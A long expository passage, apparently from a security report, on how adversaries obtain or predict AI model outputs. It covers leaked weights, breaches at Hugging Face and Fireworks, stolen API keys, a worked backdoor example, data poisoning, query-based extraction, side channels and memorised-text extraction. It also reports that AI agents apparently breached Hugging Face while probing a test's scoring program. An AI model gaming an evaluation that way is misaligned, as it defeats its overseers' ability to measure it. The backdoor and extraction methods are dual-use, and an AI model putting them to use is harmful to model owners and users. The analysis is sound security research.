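Meta's LLaMA was a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a quantized version of an older model.

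In both leaks, the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to defeat its computer security. The more partners receive a copy, the more people can pass it on. After a leak, the developer can't take the weights back and can only deploy a different model, which the leaked copy would predict less accurately.

The leaks gave people a capable model to use, which is different from helping them predict a particular service's outputs. Meta did not run a public chatbot on LLaMA at the time, so there was no deployed system whose answers the copy could predict. The leaked Mistral file was quantized, so it would have imperfectly predicted the outputs of a service running the same model at full precision.

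### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face runs the best-known model hub, a website where developers publish and store models and datasets. Such a site is an attractive target because it holds material from many developers.

The first known problems concerned access tokens, the long passwords that programs use to log in. SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* reported in 2024 that an outsider might have obtained tokens and other secrets from Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where users host demonstrations of their models. According to the same article, the security firm Lasso had earlier found more than 1,600 Hugging Face tokens exposed on the hub and on GitHub, a site for sharing code, which put organizations including Microsoft and Google at risk. A leaked token may let the finder download or change private models, depending on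 its permissions.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the 2026 intrusion began with a malicious dataset that caused one of the company's data-processing machines to run the attacker's code. The attacker then collected credentials and reached several internal groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face confirmed unauthorized access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. It did not say what the datasets contained, and it was still checking whether the attacker had reached customers' or partners' data. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean.

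The disclosure does not report the theft of any weights or identify any model trained on the exposed datasets, so as far as it shows, an adversary could not use this incident to predict a particular model's outputs. The incident does show that a company can be attacked through the data it accepts from others. A hub is exposed to this risk because it has to open and process files from strangers.

Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to a system of autonomous AI agents and found more than 17,000 recorded actions, but it did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI later reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program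 worked, rather than to steal the answers. Knowing how a scoring program works is attractive for the same reason as having a copy of a model, because it lets someone calculate the result of a submission before making it.

### The Fireworks AI intrusions of October 2026

Attackers broke into Fireworks AI twice within three weeks. The company runs and trains AI models for other companies. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, including the workplace software company Notion and the coding company Cursor.

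Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October. Someone had used internal credentials to read secrets that customers had stored for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. At first the company said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed models, training data or customers' requests, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

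The second intrusion began on 23 October, when attackers breached a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used this access to run their own program on the machines, which exposed more customer data. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company's account of these events. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted by Claims Journal.

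On 9 November Fireworks revised its first statement to say it had also discovered an impact on "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the revised statement.

Press reports differ on which intrusion exposed the models. The Bloomberg article attributes the datasets and incomplete models to the early October breach. The Russian business magazine Инк lists model weights among the exposed data just after describing the events of 23 and 24 October. The Chinese technology site DoNews summarises the bulletin in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), which gives one combined list for both intrusions.

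Bloomberg's version is the most convincing because the wording TechRadar quotes supports it. In that passage, Fireworks says that when it published its first bulletin, it knew only that stored secrets had been accessed, and then adds what it has discovered since. The bulletin appeared on 9 October, two weeks before the second intrusion, so the correction most likely refers to the first intrusion. The attackers may also have taken models in the second, since Greig's account of it mentions datasets and "other AI-related data", which could include weights.

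### What an adversary could do with the Fireworks files

The phrase "incomplete models" could mean models still in training or files with some weights missing. 杨 describes them as unfinished model weights, which fits the first meaning better.

An adversary who had both the half-trained model and the customer's dataset could continue the training, but would usually get a retrained copy rather than an exact one. The copy would probably be closer to the finished model if the customer was fine-tuning a public base model. It is unclear whether any single customer lost both the model and the dataset.

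If a thief got only some of a model's weights, their value would depend on which ones were missing. A network missing a layer can't compute anything useful. But if the missing layers came unchanged from a public model, the thief could download them and complete the copy.

In Notion's case, the attackers instead obtained chat transcripts from its AI assistant, with users' questions and the AI's replies. Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that the breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces and that most transcripts could not be linked to a particular customer.

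Notion had used Fireworks to run open-weight models for its product and to sort transcripts into categories for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their employees use AI. ua.news' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* connects the stolen transcripts with Insights. The attackers could have found the transcripts among stored files rather than intercepting them on their way to a model. This may explain why Notion confirmed the loss of conversations while Fireworks, according to 杨's summary, found no evidence that requests to its inference service or the replies had leaked.

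Each transcript gives an adversary an input x and a reply drawn from f(x), just as a query would. Transcripts also show what real users ask, which is the distribution D that matters for measuring a copy's fidelity. An adversary who invents test questions can only guess at D. To train a surrogate on the transcripts, an adversary would still need to know which model wrote each reply and what instructions it received.

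Cursor lost material that was closer to training data. The attackers obtained an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks and used it to copy files from storage the two companies shared. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes the files as records of coding sessions with AI agents, mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not switched on Cursor's Privacy Mode. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* adds that Cursor could therefore use the records for training, and that they involved fewer than 0.05% of its users.

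Some users' records could go into training, but that doesn't mean they did, or that they made up a large part of any training set. Someone who trained a model on these records might learn something about the style of Cursor's models but could not expect to reproduce the models' answers.

Fireworks also held personal data of nearly 150,000 Uber drivers, including their driving licence numbers, according to Инк. This was serious for the drivers, but the attackers could learn little from the data about how any model behaves.

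The first statements about both intrusions were too optimistic. Fireworks initially found no evidence that models or datasets were affected, but a month later it reported that some were. When it alerted Notion on 2 November, Notion's developers thought that only artificial test data had leaked, but four days later Fireworks warned them that real customer records might be involved. A developer whose supplier reports a breach is therefore safer assuming that its model has leaked until the investigation is over.

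### Why attackers steal access keys

The Fireworks attackers do not seem to have been looking for models to copy. The company linked the first intrusion to a criminal group aiming at "LLMjacking", which means using stolen keys to run language models at someone else's expense or selling that access. Infobae reports that the security firm Wiz counted at least 14 AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents between October and early November. Wiz found no common flaw and had too little evidence to attribute all the intrusions to one group.

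Wiz followed two stolen keys, and the thieves tested each within 30 minutes of obtaining it. Four days later, someone used the first key to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, and about 90% succeeded. Someone used the second key a week after its theft to make about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded. Use of the two keys cost more than $100,000 in total at list prices.

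Someone with a stolen key can query the model as an ordinary customer can, but gets neither its weights nor its training data. The key does make it easier to copy the model from its answers, because someone else pays for the queries and the operator sees them under someone else's name. A million successful requests is a large number for this purpose, as the next section shows. Copying is a possible use of stolen keys, but these cases don't document it, and Wiz's findings point to resale instead.

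### From reading to changing

Most of the incidents so far involved read access, which lets an intruder view or copy files. If some of those files contain passwords, the intruder may also gain write access, which lets them change files.

This happened to Cursor. The storage it shared with Fireworks was read-only, so the attackers could not alter anything there with the stolen key. But some of the coding records contained plain-text credentials from users' sessions. The attackers used these to get into other Cursor services, where they found a credential that let them change the company's marketplace for extensions (add-ons to its code editor).

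On 29 October, attackers replaced Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace with a malicious version (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). It stayed up for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 developers may have received it. The extension tried to install a backdoor, a hidden way to enter a computer later, but TecnoAndroid reports that programming errors kept it from working on many Windows and Apple machines.

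The attackers changed a program that connects to a model, not the model itself. Cursor said its production systems and official updates were unaffected. But someone with a credential to replace a weights file could alter a model in the same way, and customers would receive it as if it came from the developer.

### Predicting outputs without a copy

Someone who can change a model can choose its response to certain inputs, so they don't need to copy the model to predict those responses. A backdoor in a model is a hidden change that makes it give an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

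Suppose the bank's classifier also receives a feature t, which is 1 if the amount of a payment ends in 37 cents and 0 otherwise. The original model ignores it. An employee of the hosting company gives it a weight of −10:

z′ = z − 10 · t

The payment from the earlier example has z = 0.9 and a score of 0.711, so the bank blocks it. If its amount ended in 37 cents, z′ would be −9.1, the score would be about 0.0001, and the payment would go through. The employee can tell an accomplice that every payment ending in 37 cents will pass, and the accomplice doesn't need to know anything else about the model.

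Ordinary testing would probably miss the change. If one payment in a hundred ends in 37 cents and the bank normally blocks 2% of payments, the change affects about one decision in 5,000, so the altered model has 99.98% fidelity to the original. If the bank compared the two on 1,000 random payments, it would have an 82% chance of finding no difference.

The bank could still find this backdoor by reading the weights, since a −10 would stand out among four numbers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that inspection can fail in larger models. They consider a client who pays an outside company to train a classifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that someone who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered and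 original versions differ. With a secret key, the company can change the classification of any input by altering it slightly.

For some simpler kinds of network, they proved that the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The dishonest company trains the model on the client's data with the correct method and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client who checked the data and the code would find nothing wrong. The source of the random numbers therefore matters for security as well as for repeatability.

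These mathematical proofs describe what an attacker could do. They don't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor. The stronger result applies only to networks where some of the weights are random and stay fixed, which excludes commercial language models. For those models, the training data is the more practical worry.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how much training data an attacker would have to control. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed malicious documents into the data. About 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. These documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

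Training a larger model on more data gives no protection against poisoning if an attacker needs about the same number of documents whatever the size of the dataset, and not, as had seemed plausible, a fixed percentage of it. A single data vendor or labelling contractor could easily supply 250 documents, and so could anyone who publishes web pages that developers collect.

The main backdoor in these experiments was harmless and made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. An attacker who wants to predict outputs would prefer a more specific behavior, such as approving a certain kind of request. That kind of backdoor may take more documents to create or may not survive later safety training. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

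An attacker who poisons the data can't be sure that the developer will use the documents or that the model will learn the trigger, but they can check by sending the trigger to the finished service in a single query. Poisoned data can also stay useful for longer than stolen weights, which go out of date when the developer releases a new version. If the new version is trained on the same poisoned documents, it may well learn the same backdoor.

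## What can queries, hardware signals and memorised text reveal?

An ordinary customer of the bank from the earlier examples has none of its files. But if the bank showed customers the scores of their payments, four payments would be enough to work out the whole fraud classifier. Anyone can run the score formula backwards to get z:

z = ln(score / (1 − score))

| Features sent | Score returned | z |
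| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.426 | −0.3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.182 | −1.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.574 | 0.3 |

The first payment gives the bias, −0.3. Subtracting it from the other three values gives the weights 0.8, −1.2 and 0.6. The third weight is 0.6 rather than the 0.5 in the bank's file because it includes the bank's rescaling of that feature, a step that a thief with only the weights file would miss.

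In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues used confidence scores to copy models of this kind from online services, as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues recount in *Navigating the Deep* (2025). Neural networks are harder to copy exactly, but attackers can also solve for the weights of small ones.

### Solving for a small network

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, which consists of flat pieces joined at edges. Within each piece, the output changes at a constant rate as the input changes. The slope changes at inputs where a neuron switches on or off, which are called critical points.

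Jagielski and colleagues used critical points to copy networks with one hidden layer, which they call two-layer networks because they count the output layer too. A network with two inputs and a single hidden neuron shows how this works:

f(x₁, x₂) = 5 + 0.5 · max(0, 2x₁ + 6x₂ − 4)

1. The adversary keeps x₂ at 0 and varies x₁. Near x₁ = 0 the output is 5 and doesn't change. Near x₁ = 6 it is 9 and rises by 1 for every unit of x₁. These two straight lines meet at x₁ = 2. If there is only one critical point in between, the output there must be 5. The adversary sends that input and gets 5.
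2. At the critical point (2, 0), the slope along x₁ changes from 0 to 1, and the slope along x₂ changes from 0 to 3. The neuron must therefore give x₂ three times the weight of x₁.
3. The neuron's input is zero at the critical point, which fixes the bias. Up to scale, the input is x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.
4. The slopes would change by the same amounts if all the signs were reversed, so the adversary still has to find out on which side the neuron is off. Here the output is flat near x₁ = 0, so the neuron is off there. In a larger network, the adversary looks for inputs at which they can switch on one neuron without the others.
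5. Once the hidden layer is known, the output is a weighted sum of known numbers. The adversary finds the outgoing weights by least squares, which means choosing the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.

The result is 5 + max(0, x₁ + 3x₂ − 2). Its weights differ from the target's, but it gives the same output for every input, because of the rescaling described at the start.

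Jagielski and colleagues tried this on networks that recognize handwritten digits. For networks with up to 50,000 weights, the copy gave the same label as the target on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 weights, it disagreed on two. Copying the smallest network took about 150,000 queries and the largest about 1.2 million, which is roughly how many successful requests thieves made with one of the stolen keys in the last section. When the researchers used ordinary training to repair errors in the copy, they reached 99.31% fidelity on a network with 400,000 weights.

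The method needs very precise outputs, because the adversary measures slopes from tiny changes. If they move x₁ by 0.000001 where the slope is 1, the output also changes by 0.000001, and a service that rounded its outputs to four decimals would show no change. Jagielski and colleagues assumed that the adversary sees the raw logits as 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 digits, but few services return raw logits at close to that precision.

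No method of this type can be efficient for every network. Jagielski and colleagues prove that if each input feature can take p values, some networks with 3k hidden neurons take on the order of p^k queries to copy. Such a network can output zero on all but about one in p^k inputs, and the adversary can find the exceptions only by trial. With 256 brightness levels per pixel and k = 4, such a network would have 12 hidden neurons and take about 4.3 billion queries to copy.

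Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network. But a backdoor with a rare trigger works in a similar way, so a copy made from queries would probably lack it.

### Deeper networks and label-only services

When a network has more than one hidden layer, the adversary finds critical points from every layer and has to work out which layer each belongs to. They also can't set a deep neuron's inputs directly, because those inputs come from neurons in earlier layers. Small errors in the first layer of the copy cause larger ones in the second.

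Cryptographers have worked on these problems since 2020, when Carlini and colleagues pointed out that a neural network resembles a cipher. Both alternate linear and nonlinear steps, and the network's weights correspond to the cipher's secret key. The team's attack copied a network with 100,000 weights in under an hour, but it worked only on shallow networks. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported an attack on a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million weights, but they assumed that the adversary already knew the size of every weight and had to find only the signs. According to Liu and colleagues, the known method for finding the sizes failed in practice beyond the third layer.

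Liu and colleagues fixed some of its faults and copied networks with eight hidden layers using only queries. Each layer had only eight neurons. One of the networks, trained on small colour photographs, had about 25,000 weights, nearly all of them in the first layer.

All these attacks use precise numerical outputs, but most classifiers in practice return only a label. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits. For ten classes, the limit is 3.3 bits, compared with 640 bits for ten 64-bit logits.

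An adversary can still learn about the weights from labels. The inputs where the label changes from one class to another form a boundary, which bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. An adversary who measures enough of the bends caused by one neuron can calculate that neuron's weights, except for their common sign.

Finding that sign was the main obstacle until September 2026, when Ito, Miura and Todo showed how to calculate it from bends the adversary has already measured (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, 2026). With 50 bends per neuron, they got 506 of 510 signs right in the later layers of a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. They then copied complete networks with 16 neurons per layer, using only their output labels. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 inputs. These inputs were random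 numbers, so the figure doesn't directly measure fidelity on the pictures of digits or clothes that the networks were trained to recognize.

| Attack | Hidden layers and neurons | What the adversary sees | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | few layers, 100,000 weights | precise outputs | copy after about 3 million queries |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2024 | 8 layers of 256 | precise outputs | signs only |
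| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 8 layers of 8 | precise outputs | error of at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 4 or 6 layers of 16 | labels | over 98% agreement on random inputs |

Larger networks remain hard to copy, even with access to their internals. In October 2026, Biswas and colleagues gave their attack the target's internal values, including some of its true weights. Their copies of two networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs agreed with the targets on only 56.4% and 58.3% of inputs, compared with 98.9% to 99.9% for very small artificial networks. The researchers stress that high agreement doesn't show that an attack has found the right weights.

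Most attacks also assume that the adversary knows the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small window of the image, so most of its weights are zero. An adversary who recovers a neuron with nine non-zero weights in a 3-by-3 square therefore knows the window's size. The researchers recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, with few extra queries.

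Ito and colleagues, like most of the others, assume that the adversary can send any numbers as input and that the target calculates with high precision. A chatbot accepts only text and usually runs in 16-bit or lower precision, so it meets neither condition. It also has billions of weights and a different architecture. Nobody has shown that these methods could copy a whole language model.

### The last layer of a language model

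One layer of a language model is easier to recover than the rest. Most of the network turns the text into a list of d numbers, the hidden state h, and d is called the hidden dimension. The final layer multiplies h by a table W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = W · h

A model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its hidden dimension d (for example, 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096), which limits the lists of scores it can produce. For example, a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2 could have a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

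| Hidden state | Scores of the four tokens |
| --- | --- |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The third list of scores equals the first plus twice the second. Every other list this model can produce is also a combination of the first two. An adversary can therefore find d by collecting complete lists for many prompts and counting those that are not combinations of earlier ones. This count is called the rank of the collected table.

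The lists also reveal W, but not completely. For any invertible d-by-d table M, a model with the final layer W · M and the hidden state M⁻¹ · h gives exactly the same scores, so the adversary can't tell which final layer is the real one.

Carlini and colleagues used this argument against commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (March 2024). The services didn't return complete lists of scores, but OpenAI let customers raise the score of a chosen token and see the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the complete lists. For less than $20, they recovered the final layers of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, whose hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000.

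OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. In the same month, Finlayson and colleagues independently published a similar method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They estimated the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096. They also noted that the possible combinations of scores differ between models, so a customer could use them to recognize a model or notice an update.

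An adversary who has only the final layer cannot predict the model's answers, because they would also need the hidden state, and computing that takes all the other layers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, the final layer has about 410 million weights, which would be 0.6% of a model with 70 billion weights.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An adversary who can't solve for the weights can train a surrogate on the target's answers, which takes far fewer queries than exact extraction. Jagielski and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.75% accurate, using pictures from its training set without their labels. With the target's answers to 250 of these pictures, the surrogate reached 88.8% fidelity, and with 4,000 it reached 94.0%.

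These surrogates are less useful for prediction than they seem. Predicting the right answer for every test picture would have given 95.75% fidelity to this target, which is higher than the surrogate's.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, found the same with more queries. They trained three CIFAR-10 targets and gave the adversary the target's architecture and 45,000 images of the same kind as its training data. The target labelled these images. The last two columns of the table give the share of the target's correct answers and the share of its incorrect answers that the surrogate repeated.

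| Target | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's fidelity | Correct answers repeated | Mistakes repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleNet | 91.8% | 90.6% | 94.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | 93.6% | 93.5% | 98.4% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 97.1% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 51.4% |

The surrogates reproduced nearly all of the targets' correct answers but at most about half of their mistakes. Correct answers follow a pattern that the surrogate can learn from thousands of other examples. A mistake often depends on the random numbers used in the target's training, so the answers to other pictures contain little information about it. The retrained copies in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment repeated 46% of a model's mistakes, so querying the target gave no clear advantage over retraining on the original data.

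An adversary without suitable pictures does worse and may not notice. Oliynyk and colleagues also trained surrogates on 45,000 artificial pictures from an image generator. One matched the pre-trained target on 97.5% of artificial pictures it had not seen in training, but on only 74.0% of real photographs. An adversary using photographs from CINIC-10, a more varied collection, would have underestimated its surrogate's fidelity, which was 83.5% on other CINIC-10 pictures and 91.8% on CIFAR-10.

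### Distillation of commercial language models

Developers of language models call this kind of training "distillation" and use it themselves to make small models from large ones. In 2026 several of them accused others of distilling their models without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic claimed in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee. Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini models write out their reasoning.

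These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't check them against the companies' records. The companies also compete with the firms they accuse and have an interest in stricter rules for those firms. But collecting answers on this scale is clearly feasible, and competitors have a reason to do it because the answers are valuable training material.

If an average exchange had 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so 16 billion would be too few to train one from scratch. But training on these exchanges could teach a model that already writes well to solve programming problems or use tools the way Claude does.

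Such a student may become almost as capable as its teacher and still predict the teacher's words poorly, because small disagreements add up over a long answer. It might be much better at predicting decisions, such as whether the teacher will refuse a request.

There is little research on this question. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying the behaviour of models, almost half of them about image classifiers. They considered the work on other kinds of models too scattered to support general conclusions.

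### Surrogates that fit the target equally well

An adversary with a high-fidelity surrogate doesn't know which of the surrogate's predictions are wrong. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, June 2026) examines how much these predictions could change if the adversary had ended up with a slightly different surrogate.

Researchers trained a target model on each of three US census datasets, to predict whether a person has a high income, has a job, or has stayed in the same home for a year. They then copied each target with two known attacks. Fidelity was above 91% on all three datasets with Knockoff Nets. With the other attack, it was above 94% on the job and home datasets and mostly above 85% on the income dataset.

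To get alternatives, they switched off between 1% and 10% of the surrogate's neurons at random, 5,000 times at each level. They compared the predictions using discrepancy and ambiguity, two of the measures from the section on retraining. The table gives the results for levels up to 3%.

| Prediction | Largest share of people for whom one alternative changes the prediction | Share of people for whom at least one alternative does |
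| --- | --- | --- |
| High income | 8% to 10% | 20% to 74% |
| Employment | 4% to 5% | 28% to 65% |
| Same home | close to 0% | 40% to 100% |

For income, an adversary could therefore have had a surrogate that looked about as good as the deployed model but made different predictions for up to 10% of people.

The last column is less alarming than it looks, because even if each of 5,000 alternatives differed from the reference for only one person in a thousand, there could still be at least one that differed for each person. This probably happened with the third dataset, where no single alternative differed much from the reference but, for almost everyone, at least one alternative did.

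Baltz and colleagues made all the alternatives by switching off neurons in one surrogate per attack and dataset. They did not repeat the theft with new queries or new random numbers, as another adversary would. They regard their results as a conservative estimate because independent surrogates could differ more. But switching off neurons also damages a network, which may explain some of the changed predictions. Only repeated attacks could show which effect is larger.

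Results were similar with larger models. A copied classifier of chest X-rays had a fidelity of about 96%, and each alternative changed at most 4.4% of the copy's predictions, yet at least one alternative gave a different label to between 30% and 74% of the images. An adversary could rely on the predictions that all the alternatives share, as with several retrained copies.

### Signals from the hardware

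A computer that runs a model uses electricity, gives off radio waves and holds the weights in its memory. Someone with physical access to the device can measure these side channels. They matter most for models in cameras, phones and industrial equipment, because an adversary can buy or borrow such a device, whereas a customer has no physical access to the servers that run a large commercial model.

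Power analysis works because a chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it handles, for example on how many ones they have in binary. Suppose a chip multiplies an input of 3 by a secret weight that is either 4 or 5. The product is either 12 (1100 in binary, with two ones) or 15 (1111, with four ones), and 15 uses a little more power. Over many inputs, only the correct weight fits the measurements.

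In 2019 Batina and colleagues used power and electromagnetic signals to recover a digit-recognition network from a microprocessor. According to Jagielski and colleagues, the recovered weights were off by 0.0025 on average, and the method works for networks of almost any depth. Jagielski and colleagues' own query attack was over two thousand times more precise on a network of similar size, but it works only on networks with one hidden layer. Side channels like these let the adversary observe each layer as the chip computes it, which avoids the main difficulty of query attacks.

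In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) recovered models from the memory of a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The Pi was sending the models to an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in chip for running neural networks. Memory chips lose their contents more slowly when very cold, so an intruder can chill a computer, restart it and still read what was in memory. Encrypting the stored model did not help, because the computer has to decrypt it before use.

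The copying method recovered the architecture without error and the weights with an error rate of 0.04%. Copies of six models lost at most 0.5% in accuracy. The method worked well only at about −30 °C. At −10 °C, only 62% of the data survived.

A few wrong bits can ruin a copied network. In the usual 32-bit format, one flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into a number with 39 digits. An adversary can recognize such errors because trained weights typically lie between −5 and 5, as Won and colleagues found. In simulations with the higher error rates of earlier cold-memory attacks, accuracy dropped by as much as 70%, but retraining the damaged copy reduced the drop to under 10%.

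Won and colleagues compared the cost and results of several physical attacks:

| Signal or method | What the adversary recovers | Equipment cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cold memory | architecture and weights, with few errors | under $10 |
| Power use | weights | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| Electromagnetic emissions | architecture and weights | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| Deliberately caused faults | weights of the last layer | over $100,000 |

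Chips designed for neural networks also leak information about the models they run. In *TPUXtract* (2024), Kurian and colleagues used the electromagnetic emissions of Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial accelerator, to recover the type and settings of each layer with 99.91% accuracy. They did not recover the weights, so an adversary would still have to train a surrogate with that architecture. Oliynyk and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the architecture would be of limited benefit, because using the target's own architecture did not always produce the best surrogate.

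Side channels can give an adversary with physical access to a device a nearly exact copy of a small model running on it. The published results don't extend to a language model spread over many processors in a data centre.

### Training data from a model's outputs

Language models memorise some of their training text, and adversaries can extract it with queries. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues found that telling ChatGPT to repeat one word forever sometimes made it produce other text instead, including passages from its training data. They reported extracting more than 10,000 distinct memorised examples with about $200 of queries.

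How much a model has memorised depends heavily on the text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues measured this for whole books by giving a model a short passage and calculating the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a probability of at least one half, which requires an average of about 98.6% per token. The model had memorised much less of most of the other books they tested.

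Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing memorised text, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026), Ahmed and colleagues asked four models to continue the same book from its opening. The table gives the share of the book that each model reproduced almost word for word.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
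| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures don't show which models memorised more. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, which limits what anyone can extract but doesn't show what the model has stored.

These rates are for a famous book that probably appears many times in the training data. Such a book has roughly 100,000 tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. An adversary who recovered the whole book would have less than a hundred-millionth of the training set, and the book is already on sale. Memorised text is therefore a poor basis for a retrained copy.

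Memorised text is more useful for direct prediction. An adversary who knows that a model has memorised a passage needs only the text to predict how the model will continue the opening words. The prediction will also be more reliable than most, because rounding rarely changes which token the model chooses when one has a probability close to one.

An adversary who has the weights can also use them to look for training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), Morris and colleagues assumed that the adversary has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. They searched public web pages for documents that would move the weights in the same direction as fine-tuning had. A news classifier trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real training data.

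The search recovered only a substitute for the data, and the researchers measured accuracy rather than fidelity. An adversary who wanted only to predict the model's outputs would gain nothing from the search, because the weights they started with already give them an exact copy.

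## What can an adversary do with a copy, exact or imperfect?

An adversary with a copy can predict the target's answer before the target gives it. They can also try thousands of inputs in private and send only one that gets the answer they want. For example, a fraudster who experimented on a bank's real service would leave a trail of blocked payments, but with a good copy they can experiment unseen and send the bank a single payment that passes.

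### A guessing game

Knowing an answer in advance is most useful against an opponent. In matching pennies, a standard example in game theory, one player chooses heads or tails and the other guesses the choice. Let the target choose and the adversary guess, winning 1 point for a correct guess and losing 1 point for a wrong one. If a guess is right with probability p, the adversary's average gain per round is

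p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

| How the target chooses | What the adversary has | p | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| by a fixed rule | an exact copy | 1 | 1 |
| by a fixed rule | a copy that is right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| at random, with heads 70% of the time | an exact copy without the seed | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| by a fair coin | an exact copy without the seed | 0.5 | 0 |
| by a fair coin simulated from a seed | an exact copy and the seed | 1 | 1 |

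If the target plays heads 70% of the time, the adversary does best by always guessing heads. If the target instead picks heads or tails with equal probability, the copy reveals only those odds, which don't help the adversary guess.

Game theorists call a fixed choice a pure strategy and a random choice with set probabilities a mixed strategy. In matching pennies, playing heads and tails with equal probability is the only strategy that an opponent can't exploit even if they know it completely. A deterministic static model plays a pure strategy, so an adversary with a good copy can predict its choices and beat it repeatedly.

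Most deployed models can't switch to choosing their outputs at random. A bank that approved payments at random would let fraud through and turn away honest customers. A model can randomize without much loss only when several answers are about equally good.

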